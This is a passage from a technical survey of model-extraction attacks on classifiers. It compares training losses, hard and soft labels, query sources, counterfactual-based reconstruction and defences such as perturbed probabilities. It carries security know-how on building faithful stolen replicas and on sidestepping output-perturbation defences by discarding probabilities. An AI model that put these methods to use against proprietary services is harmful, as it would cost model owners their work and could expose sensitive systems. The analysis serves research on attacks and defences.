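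The two hard-label replicas have nearly equal test accuracy, 79.6% and 78.7%, but adversarial examples made on them fool the victim at rates that differ by ten percentage points. Both replicas were trained with cross-entropy, so the difference must come from the queries and the rest of the procedure. The soft-label replicas were all trained with L1, and nobody has published the same test for replicas trained with KL, so it remains unknown whether L1 also brings a replica's decision boundaries closer to the victim's.

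### The later use of L1

Later attacks have mostly adopted L1 because of the original ablation. Beetham and colleagues cite it as their reason, as does *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024), which repeats the vanishing-gradient argument for training the replica. Among these, only Sanyal and colleagues' comparison tests the choice again.

Recent papers on defences have not filled the gap. *Model-Guardian* (2025) and *DeepTracer* (2025) still present the attacks of 2020 to 2023 as the main data-free methods. *MISLEADER* (2025) runs Truong and colleagues' official code against a new defence but describes the replica's loss as KL, the loss they rejected after their ablation. Either the description is wrong or the experiment used a weaker version of the attack.

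The missing experiment would take little compute, since Sanyal and colleagues' full attack on CIFAR-10 took about five hours on a single consumer graphics card. It should test all four combinations of L1 and KL losses for the generator and the replica, each with its own learning rate and several repeated runs, and measure agreement with the victim as well as accuracy.

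## Extraction with real queries: hard labels against soft labels

An attacker who has real images can choose the queries before training starts. The loss then affects only the replica's training, whereas in a data-free attack it also shapes the queries. The victim's output limits which losses the attacker can use.

### Which losses each kind of answer allows

| Victim returns | Losses the attacker can use |
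|---|---|
| Top class only | Cross-entropy on hard labels, margin losses |
| Top few probabilities | Also KL, with all hidden classes merged into one |
| All probabilities | Also full KL at any temperature, and logit losses after conversion |
| Logits | All of these directly |

An attacker can write a hard label as a soft label, with 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. Only one term of the KL loss then remains, −log q꜀, which is cross-entropy on hard labels. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes the attacker as minimising the KL loss on soft labels, or on soft labels approximated from hard ones. The second option is the same as cross-entropy unless the attacker has another source for the missing probabilities. The logit losses cannot use a label that contains zeros, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

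Hard labels also leave the victim's confidence unknown. Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change any label. For the cat photograph, doubling them raises the probability of cat from 0.73 to 0.88. This ambiguity matters to an attacker who wants to use the replica for membership inference, though it doesn't affect agreement.

If the service returns only the top few probabilities, the attacker knows the total probability of the remaining classes but not how it is divided among them. Merging those classes into one gives a KL loss that is never higher than the full one, because merging can only hide differences between the two models.

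### What soft labels add

Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, became the standard attack with real images. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes how the attacker sends the victim a sample of ImageNet photographs, receives all the class probabilities and trains a replica that starts from a publicly available pre-trained network. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the original victims' datasets, which cover general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and eye scans.

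The goal of Knockoff Nets was accuracy, but others have since measured its fidelity. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) reran its simplest version, which chooses query images at random, with 5,000 queries and hard labels. The replicas agreed with their victims on 40% of test images for general objects, 36% for indoor scenes and 16% for birds.

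Jagielski and colleagues measured both accuracy and agreement in their learning-based attack. Their victim model, trained on a billion Instagram images, classified 84.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. They queried it with either a tenth of the ImageNet training images (about 130,000) or all 1.3 million, and trained replicas with cross-entropy on its probabilities at a temperature of T = 1.5, which they chose by random search. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels. The table gives top-5 agreement, a looser measure than agreement on the top class.

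| Replica | Images | ImageNet's labels | All 1,000 probabilities | Top five probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 130,000 | 83.0% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-200 | 130,000 | 85.0% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 93.9% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-200 | 1.3 million | 95.1% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Training on the victim's probabilities added 0.7 to 1.4 points of agreement, while training on ten times as many images added about ten points. Hiding 995 of the 1,000 probabilities made almost no difference, so a provider gains little by doing it. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of soft labels, because ImageNet's labels come from people and differ from the victim's top class wherever the victim errs. Part of the gain may therefore come from using the victim's answers. Training on the victim's hard labels would have separated the two effects.

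Most reports that compare hard and soft labels favour soft labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tabulates 44 papers on attacks against image classifiers and cites six that compared the two, all of which found that soft labels gave better replicas. Only 18 of the 44 papers measured agreement between the replica and the target model. In data-free extraction, Rosenthal and colleagues found that replicas trained on soft labels were 5.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.

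In at least one attack, however, hard labels produced the more accurate replica. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attack on a tissue-image classifier that was 85.7% accurate, using queries drawn from unrelated photographs and a different set of tissue images. The replica reached 36.3% accuracy with hard labels and 34.7% with soft ones. The paper's text gives different figures for the same experiment, 40.2% and 37.1%, but in the same order. Both replicas were poor, and the small probabilities in the soft labels may have been mostly noise because the queries were so far from the victim's task.

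### Victims as labelling services

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that most extraction attacks get little from the victim beyond labels. They gave attackers a random share of the victim's training inputs and compared attacks using the victim's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels. The victims were a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy and a BERT language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

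The soft-label replica reached 79.2% accuracy with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and 92.1% with half. Soft labels raised accuracy by about four percentage points when the attacker had few images, but made no difference when the attacker had many. Hard labels from the victim did no better than true labels. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim's labels leak little about its decision boundaries, and that an attacker with suitable images might do better to pay people to label them.

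The economic argument is convincing for a thief who wants an accurate model. The claim about boundaries goes beyond the evidence, because Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy and explicitly left fidelity out of scope. The CIFAR-10 victim errs on 4.5% of test images, so a four-point gain in accuracy doesn't establish which replica agrees with the victim more often. True labels also contain no information about the victim's mistakes.

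The choice of images also put soft labels at a disadvantage, because they are usually closest to hard labels on the victim's own training data. The four-point figure does not carry over to other tasks either. Lanzillotta and colleagues also gave students a tenth of the training images, but they used CIFAR-100, and distillation beat true labels by 25 points. Their students had only 50 images per class, compared with 500 in a tenth of CIFAR-10. Soft labels seem to help most when the attacker has few examples of each class.

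### How far hard labels can go

Oliynyk and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained three CIFAR-10 victims and attacked each with 180 configurations, which combined three replica architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries. The attacker always received hard labels, so the study shows what an attacker can achieve without KL or logit losses but does not compare losses.

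The best replica agreed with its victim on 96.8% of test images. Both were 34-layer networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and the attacker used 45,000 of the original training images. Agreement depended heavily on the source of the attacker's images, as the next table shows for an 18-layer replica of the same victim.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
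| CIFAR-10, the victim's own data | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| CINIC-10, harder images of the same classes | 73.4% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Images from a generator, Stable Diffusion | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

A thousand original images produced a more faithful replica than 45,000 generated ones. The attacker might not notice, because the replica trained on generated images agreed with the victim on 97.5% of held-out generated images. The replica trained on CINIC-10 agreed with the victim on 83.5% of held-out CINIC-10 images but on 91.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the attacker could underestimate its fidelity. An attacker who picks a loss by its score on surrogate data could be misled in the same way.

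The replicas had high overall agreement with the victim but copied its mistakes poorly. The next table breaks down this agreement for replicas that shared the victim's architecture and were trained on 45,000 original images.

| Victim | Accuracy | Agreement where victim is right | Agreement where victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, a small network | 91.8% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
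| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.1% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

The replica of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch shows why. It started from a pre-trained network and reached 96.7% accuracy, three percentage points above its victim, because it correctly classifies most of the inputs the victim gets wrong. That helps an attacker who wants an accurate model, but it makes the replica a poor copy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that soft labels raise agreement mainly on the teacher's errors, so a comparison of losses in this setting might show a large effect on agreement where the victim is wrong and almost none on overall agreement.

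Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the replica's fidelity. Most of their results fit this pattern, but the limit isn't strict, because a replica can also copy the victim's errors. One ResNet-34 replica slightly exceeded this limit, agreeing with the SimpleNet victim on 91.95% of test images when the victim was 91.76% accurate.

### Pre-trained networks as victims and replicas

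*Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* notes that Knockoff Nets worked well even when the replica and the victim had different architectures, if both started from pre-trained networks. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested this with foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on enormous datasets so that they can be adapted to many tasks. They sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to each victim, received hard labels and usually trained a replica based on ViT-L/16, a vision model with 303 million weights.

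The replica agreed with the victim on 94.3% of CIFAR-10 test images when the victim was also based on ViT-L/16, and on 73.2% when the victim was based on ResNet-18, a much smaller network. The gap was also wide on indoor scenes (60.5% against 40.2%) and on 256 kinds of object (62.9% against 46.2%).

In these experiments, the victims' owners and the attacker trained only the last layer of a pre-trained model. If both use ViT-L/16, the two models compute identical features from every image. The attacker then has to copy only a linear classifier, and the replica can represent the victim exactly. This removes much of the difficulty that makes the choice of loss important, so hard labels are nearly enough.

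The advantage largely disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the owners retrained all the victim's layers. Agreement was then about 94% for a ResNet-34 victim and 91% for one based on ViT-B/16, a smaller relative of ViT-L/16. So the 21-point gap on CIFAR-10 reflects how the victims were trained as well as which models they were based on.

The replica's architecture also affected agreement. One victim was a ViT-B/16 model for indoor scenes whose owner had trained only the last layer. With the same number of queries and the same kind of label, a ResNet-34 replica reached 25.4% agreement with this victim, and a ViT-L/16 replica reached 46.8%. Raj and Varma did not vary the loss.

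### A combined loss for medical images

Raj, Swaika and colleagues attacked two medical classifiers with 5,000 hard-label queries each. One detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images and the other detects COVID-19 in lung scans. Their method, QueryWise, combines cross-entropy with the KL loss even though the victim returns no probabilities.

The attacker first trains an ordinary replica, the anchor, on the victim's hard labels. A second network then becomes the final replica. On the queried images its loss is

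L = 0.6 × L(hard) + 0.4 × L(KL, T = 1.5)

where L(hard) uses the victim's labels and L(KL) uses the anchor's probabilities. On images that the attacker never sent to the victim, the replica learns from the anchor and from a running average of its own earlier weights, wherever the anchor is at least 95% confident.

The KL term therefore does not measure the distance to the victim. The anchor's only information about the victim comes from the same hard labels, so its probabilities can't reveal the victim's confidence. They can still help by limiting how rigidly the replica fits each label, and by letting it use thousands of unlabelled images.

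| Victim | Choice of queries | Agreement, anchor | Agreement, QueryWise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder cancer | Random | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| Gallbladder cancer | Spread out | 68.9% | 80.3% |
| COVID-19 | Random | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spread out | 68.7% | 74.8% |

The gallbladder percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 images, so the gain from 71.3% to 74.6% amounts to four images. The CIFAR-10 results are more reliable because they come from 10,000 test images. For COVID-19, agreement rose slightly while accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.9%.

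Besides adding KL to cross-entropy, Raj and colleagues added unlabelled images and a correction for uneven class sizes. Their comparison with the anchor combines all of these changes, so these gains do not show that adding KL improves fidelity.

Jagielski and colleagues had already shown that unlabelled images can help a lot when they resemble the victim's data. They gave the attacker all the victim's training images without labels and allowed only a few queries. They then compared a replica trained only on the queried images with one trained using MixMatch, which also learns from the replica's own guesses for the remaining images. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, MixMatch raised agreement from 53.6% to 88.8%, more than the 87.4% that ordinary training achieved with 4,000 queries. Most of MixMatch's benefit comes from the extra images, which its different loss makes usable.

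### The effect of the queries with the loss held fixed

Truong and colleagues tested the influence of surrogate data directly by attacking one victim trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on SVHN's house numbers, using at most 50,000 different images from each surrogate source. They trained all the replicas with the KL loss, since images from another dataset have no true label among the victim's classes. For the CIFAR-10 victim, each score reported for unrelated images is the best from all the settings tried, including temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10.

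| Source of the queries | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 victim | Accuracy, SVHN victim |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| The victim itself | 95.5% | 96.2% |

For the CIFAR-10 victim, querying with MNIST digits instead of CIFAR-100 photographs lowered the extracted model's accuracy by 56 points. Because the victim misclassifies 4.5% of test images, agreement must have fallen too, from at least 89% with CIFAR-100 to at most 42% with MNIST. By comparison, the largest difference between L1 and KL in data-free extraction was 11 points of accuracy, and that was probably partly due to the queries.

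CIFAR-100 contains none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but both sets came from the same larger collection of small photographs. Truong and colleagues also blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN or MNIST images, and accuracy declined as the CIFAR-10 share shrank.

The SVHN victim was far less sensitive to the choice of query images. Querying it with photographs of animals and vehicles worked almost as well as querying it with house numbers, and so did using house numbers that showed only five of the ten digits. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is an easier task. A comparison of losses on such a victim could show only a small difference, because almost any reasonable training produces a good replica.

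Shafran and colleagues use a straight decision boundary to show why the choice of queries matters. If the boundary is one line across the whole input space, the attacker can find its slope from queries anywhere. If the victim follows other, unrelated lines outside the region that matters, the attacker learns nothing from queries there about the boundary inside it. They built image and text victims that behave this way by returning plausible but false probabilities whenever their confidence was below a threshold. Attackers who relied on unrelated images lost accuracy, and sometimes did worse than if they had not sent those queries. No loss can correct for this, because fitting the false answers more closely does not bring the replica nearer to the real boundary.

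### Hiding or perturbing the probabilities

Providers can restrict the attacker's choice of loss by returning only the top class. They can also return altered probabilities, so that an attacker who matches them learns something wrong. Some methods add a fixed distortion to every answer, some calculate the change that would most mislead a simulated attacker, and some distort only the answers to unusual queries. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* takes this last approach for networks that classify graphs, changing the output according to whether the query's structure looks legitimate.

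A small change can affect the losses very differently. Suppose the provider raises the probability of owl for the cat photograph from 0.005 to 0.05 and lowers that of cat to match. Compared with the altered answer, a replica that had copied the original victim perfectly would have these losses:

| Loss | Loss of a perfect copy | Class is safe below |
|---|---|---|
| KL, T = 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| L1 logit | 3.1 | 1 |
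| Cross-entropy on hard labels | unchanged at 0.32 | 0.69 |

Perturbing the returned probabilities affects logit losses the most, because a small absolute change to a tiny probability changes its logarithm a lot. Cross-entropy on hard labels is unaffected as long as the top class stays the same, so an attacker who suspects perturbation can discard the probabilities and keep only the label. To stop this, the provider would have to return wrong labels, which would also harm its customers.

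Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, built the defence into the victim's training. They worked with quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits so that they can run on small devices. The quantized victim is trained to predict the true labels while moving away from the probabilities of the original, full-precision model:

L = L(true labels) − α × KL(quantized model, original model)

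A larger α pushes the two further apart. The next table gives error rates for ordinary quantization followed by those for DivQAT.

| Victim's data | Victim's error | Replica's error, Knockoff Nets | Replica's error, Truong and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% → 20.0% | 20.4% → 23.5% | 48.7% → 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3% → 42.4% | 58.5% → 65.3% | 86.0% → 95.7% |
| Traffic signs | 7.2% → 6.9% | 50.2% → 52.0% | 34.9% → 64.8% |
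| SVHN | 5.8% → 9.3% | 9.2% → 21.0% | 6.6% → 84.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the victim's accuracy by 4.5 points and the Knockoff Nets replica's by only 3.1. A faithful copy of a less accurate victim also makes more errors, so a replica's higher error doesn't prove that it is a worse copy. Khaled and colleagues therefore also measured how often replicas of four architectures disagreed with the victim, and found that disagreement rose in most cases. This result is more relevant because the attacker wants to copy the deployed model, however far it has moved from the original.

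Distorting the victim's probabilities harmed the data-free attack most. The attack estimates gradients from small changes in those probabilities, so distortion spoils its queries as well as its training. But it was already weak in these experiments, with a 48.7% error on undefended CIFAR-10, compared with 11.9% in Truong and colleagues' experiments, so the effect may differ in size for a well-tuned attack.

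Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that DivQAT may not work against attackers who use only the top class. Raj and colleagues' results suggest the same is true of other perturbing defences. They ran three hard-label attacks on a gallbladder classifier under each of three defences, and in five of the nine combinations the replica was more accurate with the defence than without it. The test set is small, but all three defences also lowered the victim's accuracy, by 0.8 to 9 points.

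### Do equally faithful replicas behave alike?

An attacker who repeats the same extraction can get a different replica. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect of chance using a victim trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the victim's exact training images and varied the initial weights and the order of the data, with ten runs for each setting.

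| Test inputs | Same initial weights and order as victim | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the victim | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Agreement on ordinary images stayed near 93% even when only tiny differences in the graphics card's arithmetic remained. On altered images, where small differences in the boundary matter most, agreement was at least about 20 points lower. The 93% limit applies to this victim and training procedure, not to learning-based extraction in general, since Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.8% on CIFAR-10.

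Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examine what agreement leaves undetermined. They extracted one replica per attack and dataset, then created up to 5,000 variants of it at each of ten settings by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. They compared the variants with a reference model using two measures. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant gives a different answer from the reference model, and discrepancy is the largest share on which any single variant does.

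On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the victim on about 96% of images at every setting. But ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, so for many patients at least one variant would have given a different diagnosis. On some tasks that used census data, the variants also differed in how evenly they treated racial groups.

Ambiguity depends on the number of variants, so a high value doesn't mean that any one variant differs much. Each of the 5,000 variants can differ on very few inputs, and those inputs can together make up almost the whole set. In one census task, ambiguity reached 100% while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Discrepancy is a better guide to how much one replica might differ from another, and on the chest X-rays it was below 4.4%. However, the variants are small alterations of a single replica, and Baltz and colleagues note that independently trained replicas could differ more.

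Agreement with the victim limits those differences. If two replicas each match the victim on 96% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on at most 8%, because at least one of them must differ from the victim wherever they disagree. This limit holds only for the kind of inputs on which agreement was measured. Near the decision boundary, where Jagielski and colleagues found 67% agreement, two replicas could disagree on up to 66% of inputs.

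## Losses that use points near the decision boundary

Guarantees based on the loss fail when the margin is zero, and replicas agree with their victims least on inputs near the decision boundary. An attacker can therefore collect points near the boundary and train the replica on them. Some methods use these points with a new loss and others use an ordinary one, so one can estimate how much of the gain comes from the loss.

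### Counterfactual explanations and boundary shift

Some services justify a decision with a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that an income $10,000 higher would have secured the loan. This gives an attacker a point just across the victim's decision boundary. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) showed that training on such points as ordinary labelled examples can produce high-fidelity replicas from few queries.

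Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, observed that this moves the replica's boundary away from the victim's. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least 60 (in thousands). The attacker queries an income of 20, which the bank rejects, and receives the counterfactual 60, which it would approve. Let the replica give an applicant with income x this probability of approval:

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(x − b)))

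Here b is the replica's boundary and w is its slope. For any slope, cross-entropy on the two hard labels is lowest when b is halfway between the points, at 40. The replica then classifies both training points correctly but approves everyone who earns between 40 and 60, whom the bank rejects.

Wang and colleagues correct the shift by sending the counterfactual back to the service and asking for its own counterfactual, which might be 59. A replica trained on 60 as approved and 59 as rejected has its boundary at 59.5 under the same cross-entropy loss. This works only if the service also explains approvals, and a bank has little reason to tell approved applicants what would have led to a rejection.

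### The clamping loss

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, changed the loss instead, so that counterfactuals for rejected applicants are enough. Ordinary queries keep cross-entropy on hard labels. For a counterfactual that the replica approves with probability q, the loss is

L(clamp) = k log(k/q) + (1 − k) log((1 − k)/(1 − q)) if q < k, and 0 otherwise

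with k usually set to 0.5. This is the KL loss for an invented soft label of (k, 1 − k), switched off once q reaches k. At k = 0.5, the loss is 0.51 for q = 0.1, 0.09 for q = 0.3 and zero for any q of 0.5 or more. Setting k = 1 gives −log q, the ordinary cross-entropy.

In the loan example, with a slope of 0.1, the clamping loss moves the replica's boundary from 40 to 60.7. Only the rejected applicant at 20 pushes the boundary up at first, because the counterfactual has no loss while the boundary is below 60. Once the boundary passes 60, the counterfactual pushes it back. The upward push can be very weak if the replica is already confident. With a slope of 1 and a boundary at 40, the gradient with respect to the rejected applicant's logit is about 0.000000002, so the boundary would hardly move. Dissanayake and Dutta penalise large weights during training, which probably helps by keeping slopes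 moderate.

A simpler loss gives every counterfactual a target of 0.5 and penalises deviations in both directions. It fails when counterfactuals lie at different distances from the boundary. If two applicants earn 20 and the service returns 60 for one and 70 for the other, the simpler loss puts the boundary at 65.5 and the clamping loss puts it at 61.3. Dissanayake and Dutta found that the fixed target gave lower agreement. They also found that counterfactuals designed to change few features, to look realistic or to survive changes in the model often lay well inside the approved region.

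Their guarantee limits how far the two models' probabilities can differ on the victim's boundary:

|victim's probability − replica's probability| ≤ (γᵥ + γᵣ) δ

The proof assumes that every point on the victim's decision boundary lies within a distance δ of some counterfactual, and that the victim and the replica give equal probabilities at every counterfactual. If their probabilities change with distance at rates of at most γᵥ and γᵣ, they differ by at most (γᵥ + γᵣ)δ on that boundary. For example, if both rates are 2 and δ is 0.05, the replica's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 where the victim's is 0.5.

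The clamping loss does not enforce the equality that the proof assumes. A loss of zero means only that the replica gives each counterfactual a probability of at least 0.5. The same argument then shows that the replica's probability on the victim's boundary is at least 0.5 − γᵣδ, but it sets no upper limit. The replica may still approve people far inside the rejected region, which is the error the loss is meant to correct. If the service returns soft labels, the ordinary KL loss enforces equality.

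Counterfactuals can also reveal a boundary without any training loss. The line from a query to its nearest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's direction at that point. For a linear victim, one such pair determines the whole boundary. For a convex boundary and d input features, Dissanayake and Dutta proved that the error of a reconstruction from n counterfactuals shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)). At that rate, halving the error with ten features takes about 23 times as many counterfactuals, although the error fell faster in their experiments. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a search algorithm that uses optimal counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and groups of trees with 100% fidelity.

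### How much the clamping loss adds

Dissanayake and Dutta attacked small neural networks trained on four tabular datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS (reoffending), DCCC (credit-card default) and HELOC (home-equity credit). Replicas trained with the ordinary loss and the clamping loss received the same 400 queries and the same counterfactuals, and differed only in k. The table gives average agreement over 100 repetitions for replicas with the victim's architecture.

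| Dataset | Test records, ordinary | Test records, clamping | Random inputs, ordinary | Random inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| DCCC | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The training points are identical, so the gains of 3 to 10 percentage points on test records come from the loss. When the replica had an extra layer, the gains were 3 to 7 points. Part of the large gain on DCCC is due to the instability of the ordinary loss there, which had a spread of 8.9 points between runs, compared with 0.9 for clamping.

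The random inputs matter because test records may miss much of the boundary. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, recommends using such inputs to support any claim of having recovered a model's function. Results on random inputs are less favourable to clamping than those on test records. In one COMPAS experiment with 100 queries and a replica larger than the victim, clamping raised agreement on test records from 84% to 91% but lowered it on random inputs from 94% to 85%.

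In another of their experiments, the attacker can get counterfactuals for approvals too. The first setup uses the ordinary loss on the queries and their counterfactuals. The second adds the counterfactuals of those counterfactuals, as in DualCF, and the third replaces the ordinary loss with the clamping loss on the enlarged set. The table gives the changes in agreement, in percentage points, averaged over DCCC and HELOC with 100 and 200 queries.

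| Replica and test inputs | Gain from added points | Further gain from clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's architecture, test records | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Victim's architecture, random inputs | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Different architecture, test records | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Different architecture, random inputs | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Adding points helped more than changing the loss in three of the four rows. Clamping mainly compensates for the lack of points on the rejected side of the boundary, so it has less to correct when the attacker has those points. It compensates only partly. On HELOC, the clamping loss with one-sided counterfactuals gave lower agreement than the ordinary loss with two-sided counterfactuals in all eight comparisons.

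Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, argue that the clamping loss overfits when queries are few. They report higher agreement for a method that compares each input with a typical example of each class. Their comparison is hard to trust because their averages and spreads for the ordinary loss are identical to those in Dissanayake and Dutta's main results on all four datasets, even though Zhao, Cao and colleagues used 500 queries instead of 400 and attacked logistic regression models instead of neural networks.

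### Boundary points with an ordinary loss

An attacker can find points near the boundary without a service that returns counterfactuals. The attacker can start with one input that the victim rejects and one that it approves, then search between them by repeated halving, as in the earlier example of a slider that morphs a cat into a fox. Eight queries shrink the interval to 1/256 of its length. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added this search and a method for finding more varied queries to an attack on tabular classifiers. The two additions raised agreement by 3.3 points on average with the same query budget and type of replica. Agreement rose by 5.9 points on datasets with continuous features but fell by 1.7 points on purely categorical ones, where two values have no meaningful midpoint.

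In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) replaced half of a student's training texts with counterfactuals but kept the usual mixture of cross-entropy and KL. For a classifier of film reviews, the counterfactual of "I loved the movie" might be "I hated the movie". With only eight training texts in total, using counterfactuals improved one type of student by more than ten points on film reviews.

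Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights, can explain the benefit of using points near the decision boundary. In logistic regression, an example contributes Fisher information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for one of the two classes. The two-class KL loss weights small logit errors by the same factor, p(1 − p). An example on the boundary, where p = 0.5, therefore contributes about as much information as 25 otherwise similar examples at p = 0.99.

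*Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes boundary points from the training images. For each image, the method chooses a target class, favoring classes to which the teacher assigns higher probability. It then follows the teacher's gradient to reduce the gap between the scores of the image's own class and the target class, and stops as soon as the target class scores higher. The student learns the teacher's soft labels for these altered images with the same cross-entropy loss, at T = 3, that it uses for ordinary images.

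To measure whether the boundaries became more similar, they compared the alteration a that takes an image across the teacher's boundary with the alteration b that takes it across the student's:

MagSim = average of min(‖a‖, ‖b‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖)

AngSim = average of (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

MagSim compares the distances from an image to the teacher's and student's boundaries, and AngSim compares the directions. If the teacher's boundary is 2 units from an image and the student's is 1.5 units away in a perpendicular direction, MagSim is 0.75 and AngSim is 0. On CIFAR-10, ordinary distillation mainly raised MagSim, whereas adding the boundary images raised both. AngSim still remained below 0.3, so the direction to the nearest point on the student's boundary was very different from the direction to the nearest point on the teacher's.

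Heo and colleagues also kept the loss fixed and varied the added images. The teacher was 92.55% accurate, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Added images | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.66% |
| Random noise | 86.73% |
| DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack | 86.95% |
| FGSM, a one-step adversarial attack | 87.06% |
| Boundary-supporting images | 87.32% |

Changing the choice of points but not the loss therefore changed accuracy by up to 0.66 percentage points. We can't infer agreement from accuracy gains this small, since the teacher errs on over 7% of images. The advantage over ordinary distillation grew when the student had fewer training images, as attackers often do. But an attacker doesn't have the teacher's gradients and would have to use the replica's.

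### Copying robustness as well as accuracy

*Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called BEST. The victim models were trained on adversarial examples, which makes them more robust, so small alterations to an input are less likely to change their answers. BEST uses the replica's gradients to alter each of the attacker's images in ten small steps until the replica gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. It then gets a hard label from the victim and trains the replica with ordinary cross-entropy. BEST uses the replica's uncertainty to approximate the victim's, and the approximation should improve as the two models' decision boundaries converge.

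The next table shows results for a CIFAR-10 victim and an attacker with 5,000 images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images altered by AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The ranges cover victims that return hard labels and those that return full outputs.

| Queries | Accuracy | Agreement | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 74–76% | 82% | 0.4–1.9% |
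| Adversarial examples (JBDA) | 64–68% | 71–74% | 6–12% |
| Three robust distillation methods | 52–64% | 58–73% | 18–23% |
| Uncertain examples (BEST) | 71.5% | 82.3% | 29.1% |
| The victim itself | 82.9% | 100% | 47.9% |

Replicas trained on ordinary images and on uncertain examples agreed with the victim almost equally often, but only the replica trained on uncertain examples (BEST) kept much of the victim's robustness. Agreement on ordinary images therefore did not reveal a large difference in where the replicas' decision boundaries lay. The loss cannot explain this difference, because with hard labels every attack based on ordinary images or adversarial examples used cross-entropy, as BEST did.

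The replica's robustness in the main experiment must have come largely from the victim's labels rather than from training on altered images. When Li and colleagues attacked a victim without robust training, the replica was not robust either. BEST needs many queries because it sends newly altered images to the victim in every training pass. Its most robust replicas took about 500,000 queries, though the attacker had only 5,000 original images.

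*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) argues that uncertain examples show only the points where many classes meet, not the boundaries between two classes. It proposes maximising the entropy of the replica's prediction instead. But entropy is also highest when all classes have equal probability, so the two searches have the same optimum and differ only in the steps they take towards it and where they stop.

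### Matching gradients

A loss can also describe the area around a point by comparing how the two models' outputs change there. Sobolev training adds a penalty for differences between their gradients with respect to the input x:

L(Sobolev) = L(outputs) + λ Σᵢ ‖∇vᵢ(x) − ∇sᵢ(x)‖²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the slider example, the attacker needed soft labels at two positions to place the boundary at 3.5. An attacker who also knew the slope at position 1 could do so from that position alone.

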